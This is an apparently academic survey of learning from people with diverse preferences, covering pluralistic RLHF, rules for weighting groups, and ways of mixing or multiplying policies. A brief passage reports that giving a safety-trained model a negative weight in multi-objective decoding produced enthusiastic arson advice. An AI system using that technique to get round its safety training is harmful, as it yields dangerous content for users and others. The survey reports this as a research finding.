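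Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole data set by r², the share of the variation in scores that differences between responses explain. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons in which raters were asked to choose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless response in the other. With the normal-distribution version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but only 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected the split without labels, though the split was already known.

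The next experiment used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scores the harmful response above a safe one. The last two rows use the version with a fixed list of scores.

| Score used | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
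| Single score | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean of the distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Lowest 1% of the distribution | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by the low end of their distributions, rather than by the mean, more than halved the jailbreak rate without reducing helpfulness. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on their scores.

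Such caution suits harmful requests, where a response that scores very badly by one standard is probably bad. It suits the summaries less well. Two of the three types score a short summary 0, and two score a long one 0, so the cautious choice is again medium. The distributions also don't show which scores come from the same person, so they can show that people disagree about length but not that a user who liked one long summary will probably like the next.

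### A few rewards and a policy for the worst-off

The mixture model from the earlier sections does keep a person's tastes together. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied it to language models, fitting several reward models by EM. They also proved a limit on how well a single reward can serve each group. If group m supplies a share α_m of the feedback, the parameters of the pooled reward differ from the group's own by at least

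ε (1 − α_m) / 4D,

where D limits the size of the features and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups that supply 10% and 90% of the feedback, this minimum error is nine times as large for the smaller group.

Their test used film reviews, with a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted concise text. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness altogether. MaxMin-RLHF instead looks for the policy π that maximises

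min over m of E[r_m(x, y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so it always works to improve the result for whichever group currently does worst. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this outperformed earlier methods on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a cheaper way to combine preferences, objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning is expensive.

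EM-DPO uses no reward models. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it jointly learns the share of each preference type and a policy for each type. It then selects the policy whose largest regret across the groups is smallest, where a group's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that group. Shirali and colleagues object that EM makes training much more complicated and has no guarantees, and that identifying the types requires additional assumptions.

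### A code for each user

Users' tastes may not fall into a few types. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which describes each user by a latent code z, a vector of numbers that can vary continuously. The reward model r(y, z) takes this code as an extra input. Unlike ordinary RLHF, VPL needs several comparisons known to come from the same user.

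An encoder network turns a user's comparisons into a normal distribution q(z | comparisons). Training maximises

E[log P(choice | y₁, y₂, z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z)),

where z comes from q, and p(z) is a fixed prior over codes. The first term rewards codes that help to predict the user's other choices. The second keeps the codes close to the prior, so that the encoder doesn't simply memorise each user.

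For language models, a pretrained model first turns each prompt and response into a vector. The encoder processes each of the user's comparisons separately, then combines the results with an attention layer that learns how much weight to give each one. A small network takes a code drawn from q and the vector for a new response, and outputs the reward. With larger data sets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to show the model every training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the user's other answers.

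The codes create a difficulty with scale. In practice, the learned rewards had very different sizes for different values of z. A policy trained on all of them at once would then learn mostly from the users with the largest numbers. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward with the probability that this user would prefer the response to a randomly chosen alternative:

r′(y, z) = E[P(y preferred to y′ | z)], averaged over the alternatives y′ in the data.

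This is a Borda score computed for one user instead of the whole pool. It always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks responses in the same order as that user's reward. But the gaps between scores still depend on which alternatives are in the data, and they affect any policy that has to trade one outcome off against another.

In simulated robot tasks, policies that received the code put objects where each user wanted them more often than policies trained on a single reward or on a distribution of scores. Choosing questions by information gain halved the number of questions needed to reach the same performance.

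Poddar and colleagues had to construct the users for the language tests because no large data set recorded realistic disagreements. In "Pets", two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the two in between. The other users are based on UltraFeedback, a public data set that scores responses on several qualities, and each user cares about only one of these, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2 predicted the user's choice.

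| Data | Single reward | Distribution of scores | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

With Llama 2, a larger model, VPL reached 76.4% for the two UltraFeedback users in a single run. The UltraFeedback tests identified a user from two to eight answers to questions from a fixed set. VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of these answers were wrong. When half were wrong, which makes the answers useless for identifying the user, VPL did no worse than a single reward.

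A single reward scores about 50% partly because the data for two users leave out, by design, the pairs on which they agree. A model that isn't given the user's identity can then do little better than chance. In the first row of the table, by contrast, people agree on most pairs, and a single reward scores 95% although it fails on many of the disputed ones. A high average accuracy therefore doesn't show that pooling is harmless.

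### A person unlike anyone in the training data

An encoder trained on one group of people may misjudge somebody with very different tastes. One way to adapt without retraining is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to work out a user's preferences as the interaction went on (*Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*). Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) ask whether this still works for a person unlike anyone in the training data (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*).

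The analysis uses a one-layer transformer with linear attention. The transformer summarises a person's answers by averaging z φ̃ over them, where z is +1 or −1 depending on which of two responses the person chose, and φ̃ is the difference between the two responses' features. It then applies a fixed linear map to this average to predict the person's next choice.

Suppose there is one feature, the difference is always 1, and the person's reward weight is θ. The average then approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. A linear map that is correct for θ = 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates a weight of 2.1 for a person whose weight is 4. Even with more examples, it would predict that this person chooses the better response 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

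Sun and colleagues also use the time each person takes to answer. In their model of decision-making, evidence builds up faster when the reward difference is larger, so stronger preferences lead to quicker answers. The average choice divided by the average response time then equals twice the reward difference. Because this relationship has no curve, a linear map is enough.

In simulations, including response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar type of person from 78% to 89% with the simple transformer, and from 69% to 88% with GPT-2. For familiar types, accuracy fell slightly. In the test on real people, 42 participants chose between gambles over food. After 16 example choices from a group the model had not seen in training, including response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 63% to 71%.

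According to the paper's introduction, adapting to new people from binary choices alone is impossible even for expressive transformers, but the proof covers only the simple transformer. In the example with one feature, the averages 0.46 and 0.96 are different, so a model that can invert the curve could recover both weights. The GPT-2 results show that the problem also occurs in larger models, but they don't show that it must. Response times may be harder to use for chatbot responses than for food choices, because a rater who takes longer may just be reading a longer response.

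### Rewards that vote like the population

All of these methods except the distribution of scores aim to estimate what particular people or types of people want. Pairwise calibration is an easier target. A set of rewards with weights α_m is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y₁ and y₂, the total weight of the rewards that score y₁ above y₂ equals the share of people who prefer y₁.

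In the summary example, the population splits almost evenly on every pair. 50.3% prefer medium to short, the same share prefer medium to long, and short and long tie. Two equally weighted rewards, one ranking the summaries long, medium, short and the other ranking them in reverse, match these splits to within 0.3 percentage points. A single reward that always picks the same summary in a pair would miss each split by about 50 percentage points.

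Neither of these two rewards puts medium first, although a third of the users do. A calibrated set can therefore reproduce how divided people are without its rewards matching the actual groups. This makes calibration possible with anonymous comparisons, from which the groups often cannot be identified. It also means that the rewards in the set do not necessarily describe real users, and their weights are not necessarily the sizes of real groups.

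### Averaging, protecting the worst-off and sharing

Even if the learner knows what each type wants, somebody still has to decide what a single policy should do for all of them. The next table applies four rules to the summary example, leaving out the KL penalty. The last three columns show each type's average reward.

| Rule | Short / medium / long | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 50% / 0% / 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
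| Highest reward for the worst-off type | 0% / 100% / 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest largest regret | 50% / 0% / 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First choices in proportion | 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 |

(For the highest average, any other split between short and long would do equally well.)

The best argument for averaging is that it accounts for how much people care, as it must in the Pell Grant example. It also avoids a technical problem with protecting the worst-off. Adding 5 to all of type C's rewards wouldn't change that type's choices, but C would no longer be the worst-off type, and the rule in the second row would switch from medium to an even split of short and long. The average would still rank the responses in the same order. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards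 that fits the data.

Averaging the types' rewards still requires a common scale, and choices alone cannot determine that scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Computing the average reward also requires more than anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues consider data in which one rater of each type judges every pair, and use only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of all the raters choosing y₁ rather than all choosing y₂ equal exp(Σ [r_m(y₁) − r_m(y₂)]), summed over types. When the three types compare a long summary with a medium one, they are unanimous in only 9% of cases, but 73% of those verdicts favour the long summary, which also has the higher average reward. In a test with Llama-3-8B and simulated raters who differed about length, using only unanimous verdicts raised agreement with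 the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO.

Discarding 91% of the verdicts is wasteful, but Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a training loss of this kind must discard the split verdicts to find the best policy reliably. Fitting a reward for each type and averaging the results avoids this waste but requires training and storing more models.

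A rule that protects the worst-off group ignores the mixing weights, so a group that supplied 2% of the comparisons counts as much as one that supplied 60%. This is an advantage if the small group has a lot to lose or if the shares are unreliable. But a spurious mode fitted to a handful of odd answers counts just as much, and so does a group that wants instructions for hurting people. If the policy refuses such requests, that group is the worst-off, and the rule would push the policy towards satisfying it.

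Proportional representation doesn't need to compare rewards between groups, since it uses only what each group would choose and how large the group is. A minority can count on getting the response it would choose some of the time, whereas a rule that always picks one winner may never give it that response. But unless the system can tell who is asking, each user often gets a response meant for somebody else. Proportional representation also relies more heavily on the group weights than the other rules do.

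### Whose votes the weights count

Mixing weights measure each mode's share of the answers rather than its share of people, and they leave out anyone who was never asked. In the Pell Grant example, the raters are the company's customers, so students who cannot afford the service are excluded. Raters for HH-RLHF judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half, so the weights of those two modes reflect how the developers divided the work, not how many people hold either view.

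Developers who know who the raters are can correct some of this by reweighting the data to match a known population. They still have to choose the population, which might be the users, the citizens of a country or everyone the responses affect. Shirali and colleagues consider the choice of rule a social and policy question as well as a technical one, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

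Some modes would be unacceptable even if their shares were accurate. If 3% of the comparisons come from raters who reward insults, a proportional policy will insult users in about 3% of its conversations, and a calibrated set of rewards will include the insulting one with its correct weight. Averaging reduces the influence of such a mode, but it can still shift the policy towards insults where the other raters are nearly indifferent. Developers can rule out some behaviour before applying any weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a broadly shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preferences in some cases. The learner cannot get that standard from the comparisons, because it treats a preference for insults and a preference for short summaries alike, as rewards that fit the data.

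## What it means to mix policies

Once a learner has found the reward modes and somebody has set their weights, the machine can train a sub-policy for each mode and mix the sub-policies to decide how to act. "Mixing" can mean several different operations, which can produce very different behaviour from the same sub-policies and weights.

### Five operations

Let π_m be the sub-policy for mode m and α_m its weight.

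- Drawing once per episode: the machine picks mode m with probability α_m at the start and follows π_m to the end. This is a mixture of policies in the strict sense.
- Drawing at every step: the machine picks a mode afresh before each action, so the probability of action a in state s is Σ α_m π_m(a | s).
- Averaging actions: each sub-policy proposes an action, such as a steering angle, and the machine takes the weighted average Σ α_m a_m.
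- Averaging rewards: the machine forms the single reward Σ α_m r_m and trains one policy for it.
- Multiplying policies: the probability of an action is proportional to Π π_m(a | s)^α_m, so an action needs some support from every mode.

Suppose a car passes two forks in each episode. Mode L always goes left and mode R always goes right, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the car draws a mode once per episode, it takes the route left-left (LL) in 60% of episodes and right-right (RR) in 40%. If it draws a new mode at each fork, it takes LL in 36% of episodes and RR in 16%. In the other 48%, it turns left at one fork and right at the other, which neither mode would do. If LL and RR lead to different towns and the other routes are dead ends, drawing at each fork gets the car stuck in almost half of episodes, although either mode alone would always reach a town.

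The other three operations give different results. If a left turn is −1 and a right turn is +1, the average action is −0.2, which steers the car into the ground between the two roads. If each mode's reward is 1 for a turn in its own direction and 0 otherwise, the averaged reward is 0.6 for a left turn and 0.4 for a right turn, so the best policy always goes left. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't work here, because each turn has probability zero under one of the modes, which makes every product zero.

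Drawing a mode once lowers the average reward when the car has no information about the passenger's mode. Suppose 60% of passengers want left turns and 40% want right turns. Always going left earns an average reward of 1.2 per trip, while drawing a mode once earns 1.04. If the car had each passenger's mode as an input, it would earn 2.

Averaging the rewards is better if the weights are degrees of belief about a single passenger's aim and the car cannot determine that aim, as when Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' learner could not identify a driver's style with certainty.

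### Left, straight or right

Multiplying policies makes more sense when every mode gives every action some probability. Suppose mode L goes left, straight and right with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and mode R has the same probabilities with left and right swapped. The two modes have equal weights. There is only one decision, so drawing a mode once is the same as drawing one at every step.

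| Operation | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a mode | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Average the actions | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average the rewards and maximise | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Multiply the policies | 24% | 52% | 24% |

For the product, left gets √(0.80 × 0.01) = 0.089, straight gets √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.19 and right gets 0.089. Dividing by their sum, 0.369, gives straight a probability of about 52%. Straight is not the most likely action under either mode, but it is the only one with a probability above 0.01 under both.

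The rewards in the third row come from the Boltzmann model with β = 1, in which a reward is the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. Left has a reward of −0.22 under mode L and −4.61 under mode R, which average to −2.41. Straight has a reward of −1.66 under both. The product is the Boltzmann policy for the averaged reward, so multiplying policies is a softer version of averaging rewards.

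Whether going straight is sensible depends on what lies ahead. If there is an obstacle, both modes should give going straight a very low probability. Suppose the probabilities of left, straight and right are 0.989, 0.001 and 0.010 for mode L, and the reverse for mode R. The product then goes straight only 0.5% of the time. Averaging the actions still sends the car into the obstacle, because it ignores the probability that either mode gives the resulting action.

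### A policy that infers its own mode

A machine that draws a mode at the start has to remember it. It can produce the same trajectories without a draw by working out, from its own actions so far, which mode it could be following. Let h_t be the history up to state s_t. Applying the E-step formula to this unfinished episode gives the current responsibility z_m(h_t) of each mode. The history-dependent policy then weights the sub-policies by these responsibilities:

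π(a | h_t) = Σ z_m(h_t) π_m(a | s_t).

To see why this reproduces the mixture, let S_t = Σ α_m Π π_m(a_i | s_i), with the sum over modes and the product over the steps i < t. This is the total probability that the mixture gives to the first t actions in the states where they occurred, and z_m(h_t) is mode m's share of it. Substituting the responsibilities into the policy shows that it takes action a_t with probability S_{t+1}/S_t. Over an episode of T steps, these fractions multiply to

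(S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × … × (S_T/S_{T−1}) = S_T,

because everything else cancels and S₀ = 1. The chances of the next states are the same for both policies, so every trajectory has the same probability under both.

At the first of the two forks, this policy goes left with probability 0.6. If it goes left, the responsibility of mode L becomes 1, so it goes left again. It therefore takes LL 60% of the time and RR 40% of the time, as the mixture does.

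With the softer modes from the table, one left turn raises the responsibility of mode L from 0.5 to 0.988, so the probability of going left again is 0.79. Going straight instead leaves both responsibilities at 0.5, because both modes are equally likely to go straight. The machine needs to store only one number per mode. After each action, it multiplies each mode's number by π_m(a_t | s_t), then rescales the numbers to add up to 1.

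The equivalence holds only while the machine chooses its own actions. Suppose it has started to follow mode L, and a passenger grabs the wheel and turns right. A machine that drew mode L at the start will still go left at the next fork. A history-dependent policy will shift towards mode R if its history records the passenger's turn as the machine's own action. This may help if the passenger wanted to change the route, but not if they were only avoiding a pothole.

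### A policy that looks only at the current state

It would be simpler to have a stationary policy, which chooses actions from the current state alone. One can match the mixture in a weaker sense, by having the same occupancy measure. For mode m, this is

x_m(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)], summed over steps t,

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount on later steps. It counts how often, in expectation, the sub-policy visits state s and takes action a there. Because the mixture follows π_m in a share α_m of episodes, its occupancy measure is x(s, a) = Σ α_m x_m(s, a).

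Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that the stationary policy

π̂(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), summed over all actions a′,

has exactly this occupancy measure. The proof relies on a bookkeeping rule. The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states:

Σ x(s, a) = P(start in s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

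where the left sum runs over actions and the right sum over all previous states and actions. Every sub-policy's occupancy measure obeys this rule. The rule is linear and the weights add up to 1, so the weighted average obeys it too. Syed and colleagues also show that any non-negative x that obeys the rule is the occupancy measure of the policy x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′).

If d_m(s) is the total number of discounted visits that mode m makes to s, we can rewrite the stationary policy as

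π̂(a | s) = Σ α_m d_m(s) π_m(a | s) / Σ α_k d_k(s).

Each sub-policy's weight therefore depends on how often it visits the state. Suppose two equally weighted sub-policies, L and R, reach a bridge at the same time of day, L in 80% of its episodes and R in 20%. At the bridge, the stationary policy gives L a weight of 0.8. Drawing a new sub-policy at every step would give L a weight of 0.5 there, and would also use sub-policies in states that they never reach on their own.

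### When the stationary policy is enough

If the reward adds up over states and actions, a policy's expected total reward is Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), where x is its occupancy measure. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture therefore has the same expected total reward under every such reward function, including that of each mode. If a collision is a state, the two policies also collide equally often. A stationary policy built from two safe ways around an obstacle will therefore not hit it if the occupancy measures are exact.

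But the two policies can produce different trajectories. Suppose left and right at the first fork lead to separate roads, each with its own second fork. Only mode L reaches the second fork on the left road, so the stationary policy always goes left there and reproduces the mixture exactly. If the roads rejoin before the second fork, both modes pass through the same state. The stationary policy then goes left with probability 0.6, whatever it did at the first fork, and 48% of its routes combine one left turn with one right turn, which neither mode would do.

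On the rejoining roads, both policies make 1.2 left turns per trip on average, so a reward that counts left turns gives them the same average score. A passenger who judges the route as a whole might give 1 point if both turns are in the same direction and nothing otherwise. The mixture always earns this point, but the stationary policy earns it only 52% of the time. The number of left turns also varies more under the mixture, which makes either none or two, while the stationary policy often makes one. This difference matters to anyone who wants to avoid extremes.

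One solution is to add the first turn to the state. The passenger's reward is then an ordinary reward for the second turn, and the stationary policy matches the mixture again. In a long episode, the state might have to include much more of the past, and the responsibilities compactly store what matters for the mixture.

### Mixtures in apprenticeship learning

Policies of this kind appeared in reward learning before anyone used them to represent several aims. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a policy that does as well as a single expert whose reward is unknown. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, w · φ(s). The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, is the expected discounted total of each feature. A policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the expert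 therefore earns nearly the same reward, whatever w is.

The algorithm starts with any policy π and measures its feature expectations μ(π). It then finds the reward weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is more than ε, it adds the best policy for those weights and searches for new weights. Once the margin is at most ε, it chooses probabilities λ_i that bring Σ λ_i μ(π_i) as close as possible to the expert's feature expectations. The final policy draws one π_i with these probabilities at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends.

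The expert may trade off features in a way no single policy in the collection matches. Suppose a driver spends 60% of every trip in the right lane and 40% in the middle lane, and the only features are the shares of time in each lane. A policy that maximises a weighted sum of these shares will normally stay in one lane. A mixture that stays in the right lane on 60% of trips and in the middle lane on 40% matches the expert's average share of time in each lane, but it never changes lanes during a trip as the expert does.

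The policies in such a mixture are the best responses to a series of guesses about one person's reward, so they need not correspond to reward modes. Their probabilities are chosen to make the averages match. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. The final mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, because any average of points in k dimensions is also an average of at most k + 1 of them.

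The driving experiment in the same paper did not use the mixture. One of the researchers drove in each of five styles for two minutes, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording, and the researchers then picked one policy by inspection. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle lane and 13% in the left lane. The chosen policy spent 60%, 23% and 9% of the time in those lanes. A single policy can match lane shares this closely because it can respond to the traffic.

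Syed and colleagues developed their conversion to replace mixtures like this one, because stationary policies are easier to describe and behave more naturally. They also give a linear program that finds a policy without first building a mixture. It searches directly over occupancy measures for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert, whichever of several known rewards applies. In their experiments it was up to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

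### Learning from like-minded teachers

With several teachers, an obvious mixture to aim for picks one teacher uniformly at random at the start of each episode and copies that teacher to the end. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, ask how good this uniform mixture is. They assume one true reward, with weights w*. Each teacher acts optimally for a reward with weights w* plus random noise, so the teachers disagree only because of this noise.

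Their first result concerns algorithms that match feature expectations, such as Abbeel and Ng's. If such an algorithm matches the average features of all the teachers' trajectories to within ε/3, its policy earns within ε of the uniform mixture under the true reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires long enough trajectories and at least

n = 72 d ln(2/δ) / [ε² (1 − γ)²]

teachers, where d is the number of features. With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 266,000 teachers, while total rewards lie between about −32 and 32. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the number can be large, and point to an earlier system that learned from 1.3 million people.

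If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the uniform mixture and the best policy grows no faster than dσ. Adding teachers does not eliminate this gap, because each new teacher adds a similarly distorted policy.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that no algorithm can always do better than the uniform mixture. They construct a problem in which, for every algorithm, there is some possible true reward under which it earns no more than the uniform mixture, even if it knows the exact distribution of the teachers' policies. The proof starts with one decision among three actions. One action is fairly good on each of two qualities, and each of the others is very good on one quality and slightly bad on the other. The true reward values both qualities equally, so the balanced action is best. But noise makes many teachers favour one quality or the other,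 and with suitable numbers exactly a third of them choose each action.

The proof then adds two more qualities so that, under a different true reward, another action is best but the teachers still split into equal thirds. An algorithm given only this split cannot determine which action to recommend.

This is a worst case, and the full version of the paper shows that a learner can sometimes do much better. For problems with a single state, Noothigattu and colleagues look for a true reward that would produce the observed shares of choices, given noise of known size. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method often found the best action even when few teachers chose it, which following the most common choice could not do. The method requires the true reward to be identifiable and assumes that the teachers' noise has a particular form.

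The results do not apply to reward modes. If half a household wants the banana on the top shelf and half wants it on the bottom shelf, neither preference is a noisy copy of the other, and there is no single true reward by which to judge the mixture. Matching average features also discards the information that distinguishes the modes. On the rejoining roads, a policy that goes left with probability 0.6 at each fork makes as many left turns on average as the mixture of LL and RR, so an algorithm that matches only the number of left turns could return either.

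### Multiplying language models

Developers of language models often want to change the balance between several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, without training a new model each time. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called multi-objective decoding (MOD), which multiplies the probabilities from models each trained for one aim.

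The earlier formula for RLHF shows why a product is the right operation. It makes the probabilities of model m proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r_m(x, y)/η), where r_m is the model's own reward and η sets the size of the KL penalty. Now raise each model's probability to the power α_m and multiply. Because the weights add up to 1, the factors of π_ref combine into a single π_ref, and the exponents add:

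Π π_m(y | x)^α_m ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(Σ α_m r_m(x, y)/η).

The right-hand side is the policy that RLHF would produce for the averaged reward Σ α_m r_m. The product therefore gives the same policy as retraining on that reward, and changing the balance only requires changing the α_m. The match is exact if all the models start from the same reference model, use the same η and have reached their optimum.

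The KL penalty is essential here. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rewards and four responses:

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Without a penalty, the first model always gives response 1 and the second always gives response 2, so their outputs don't show that response 4 is a better compromise than response 3. With a penalty, each model keeps some probability on every response, and together these small probabilities show that response 4 is better. If η = 0.1 and the reference model treats the four responses equally, the equal-weight product gives response 4 about 98% of the time, although it is neither model's most likely response. A mixture that picked one of the models at random for each conversation would almost always give response 1 or response 2.

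The product does not always choose a compromise. In the earlier example of three types of readers, it would almost never write a medium-length summary, because short and long ones have a higher average reward.

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and there are too many possible responses to multiply the models' probabilities for each one. MOD therefore applies the rule to each token. It adds up the models' log probabilities with the chosen weights and picks the token with the highest total. This can miss conflicts between the models later in the response. Suppose two equally weighted models give openings A and B the same probability. After A, their probabilities for what follows are identical. After B, there are two possible continuations, and each model gives 99% to a different one and 1% to the other. Sampling from the product over whole responses would produce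 A 83% of the time, but the token-by-token rule scores the two openings equally. Shi and colleagues list this approximation among the method's limitations. MOD also has to run all the models at once, and they must share the same set of tokens.

In one test, the researchers trained three versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, one to be helpful, one to be harmless and one to be humorous. With equal weights on the three goals, MOD earned 12.8% more reward overall than parameter merging, which averages the networks' parameters instead of multiplying their output probabilities. MOD did worse than full retraining at balancing harmlessness with humour, but retraining requires a new model for every set of weights.

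Another test combined three models, one trained for code, one for safety and one for general response quality. The table lists their weights in that order.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD, about one third each | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
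| MOD, 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

The paper reports gains of 7.9% to 33.3% for the last row, but only relative to the code model. The other two models did better at mathematics. With nearly equal weights, the product was better than all three models at reasoning and worse than all three at coding. A product with the highest average reward can therefore lose a skill that one of its components has. The formula also fits this test less well because the code model was trained with supervised learning on examples instead of RLHF.

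The weights can be negative, as long as they add up to 1. With a weight of 5 on a model trained for better answers and −4 on a model trained for safer ones, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and MOD gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone who can read the two models' probabilities can therefore use the safer model to produce harmful answers, without training a harmful model.

### Finding the weights without retraining

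With MOD, someone has to supply the weights. *MPO* also multiplies existing models, but it can calculate the weights that make the lowest reward as high as possible. MaxMin-RLHF has the same aim.

The method first normalizes each reward by subtracting a constant for each prompt, so that the reward becomes η log [π_m(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards then has no effect, which removes one of the problems with protecting the worst-off. But the zero point is still a convention, and the method does not show whether one group cares more than another.

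For any fixed weights λ_m, the best policy is the product of the models, and its averaged reward minus the KL penalty is η log Z(x), where

Z(x) = Σ Π π_m(y | x)^λ_m, with the sum over responses and the product over models.

The worst-off reward equals the smallest weighted average of the rewards over all choices of weights. A minimax theorem lets us first find the best policy for each set of weights and then choose the least favourable weights. The solution is therefore the product whose weights minimise the average of log Z(x).

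Z is 1 if the models are identical, and it falls the more they disagree. In the example with left, straight and right, Z is 0.369 with equal weights and 0.386 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The rule uses the weights that minimise Z, which are equal here by symmetry, so the policy would go straight 52% of the time. This would be true even if 90% of people wanted to go left, because a rule for the worst-off doesn't depend on the size of each group.

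To find the weights, MPO starts with equal ones and updates them repeatedly. For each update, it samples a prompt and several of the reference model's responses, uses them to estimate how log Z changes with each weight, multiplies each weight by a factor that lowers log Z, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The language models do not change, so each update adjusts only one number per model.

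The main test used the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, and the goal was again helpful, harmless and humorous answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the reference model. The table shows each method's lowest win rate across the three qualities.

| Method | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with a single aim | 44.4% | 47.6% |
| Parameter merging | 44.8% | 50.0% |
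| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO had the highest minimum in both cases. At η = 0.1, its lead was less than two percentage points, and every method lost to the reference model on at least one quality. At η = 0.5, only MPO beat the reference model on all three.

In the run with η = 0.1, the weight of the humorous model fell almost to zero because the harmless model's answers were already humorous enough. This is reasonable when the aim is to raise the lowest score, but people who wanted the humorous model's own answers would no longer get them. An episode-level mixture would still use that model in a fixed share of conversations.

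MPO also assumes that someone has already sorted the preference data by aim and trained a model on each part. With unlabelled comparisons, a learner would first have to sort them by aim, and any sorting mistakes would carry over into the product of the resulting models.

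## Building a policy that keeps its modes apart

Systems with several modes usually have one of two layouts. In the first, each mode has its own neural network, and a short list holds the mixing weights. In the second, a single network takes the state and a latent code that selects the mode.

Separate networks for each mode take more memory, and each has to learn common skills such as balancing. But an engineer can test, replace or delete one without changing the others. A shared network learns common skills once, but training it on one mode can damage another, and the damage is hard to locate because no part of the network belongs to a single mode.

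### Reusing old policies for a new user

Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, use separate networks for a robot whose users arrive one after another. Their method, DMSRD, keeps one policy for each strategy learned so far. When a new demonstration arrives, it takes up to three steps:

1. It draws many random lists of weights and runs the resulting mixed policies in a simulator. It keeps the list whose visited states are closest to the demonstration, measured by KL divergence.
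2. If the divergence is below a threshold, it stores the list of weights and trains no new policy.
3. Otherwise, it trains a new policy on the demonstration with AIRL. It then keeps either the new policy or the best mixture, whichever is closer to the demonstration.

The "mixture" averages the actions that the policies propose, rather than drawing one policy per episode. In the paper's example, one user teaches a table-tennis robot a topspin stroke, another teaches it a lob, and a third wants some of both, so averaging makes sense. But if a car can pass an obstacle on either side, averaging the two actions would cause a crash. The second step offers some protection, because a crashed car never reaches the states beyond the obstacle, so its divergence from the demonstration should be large.

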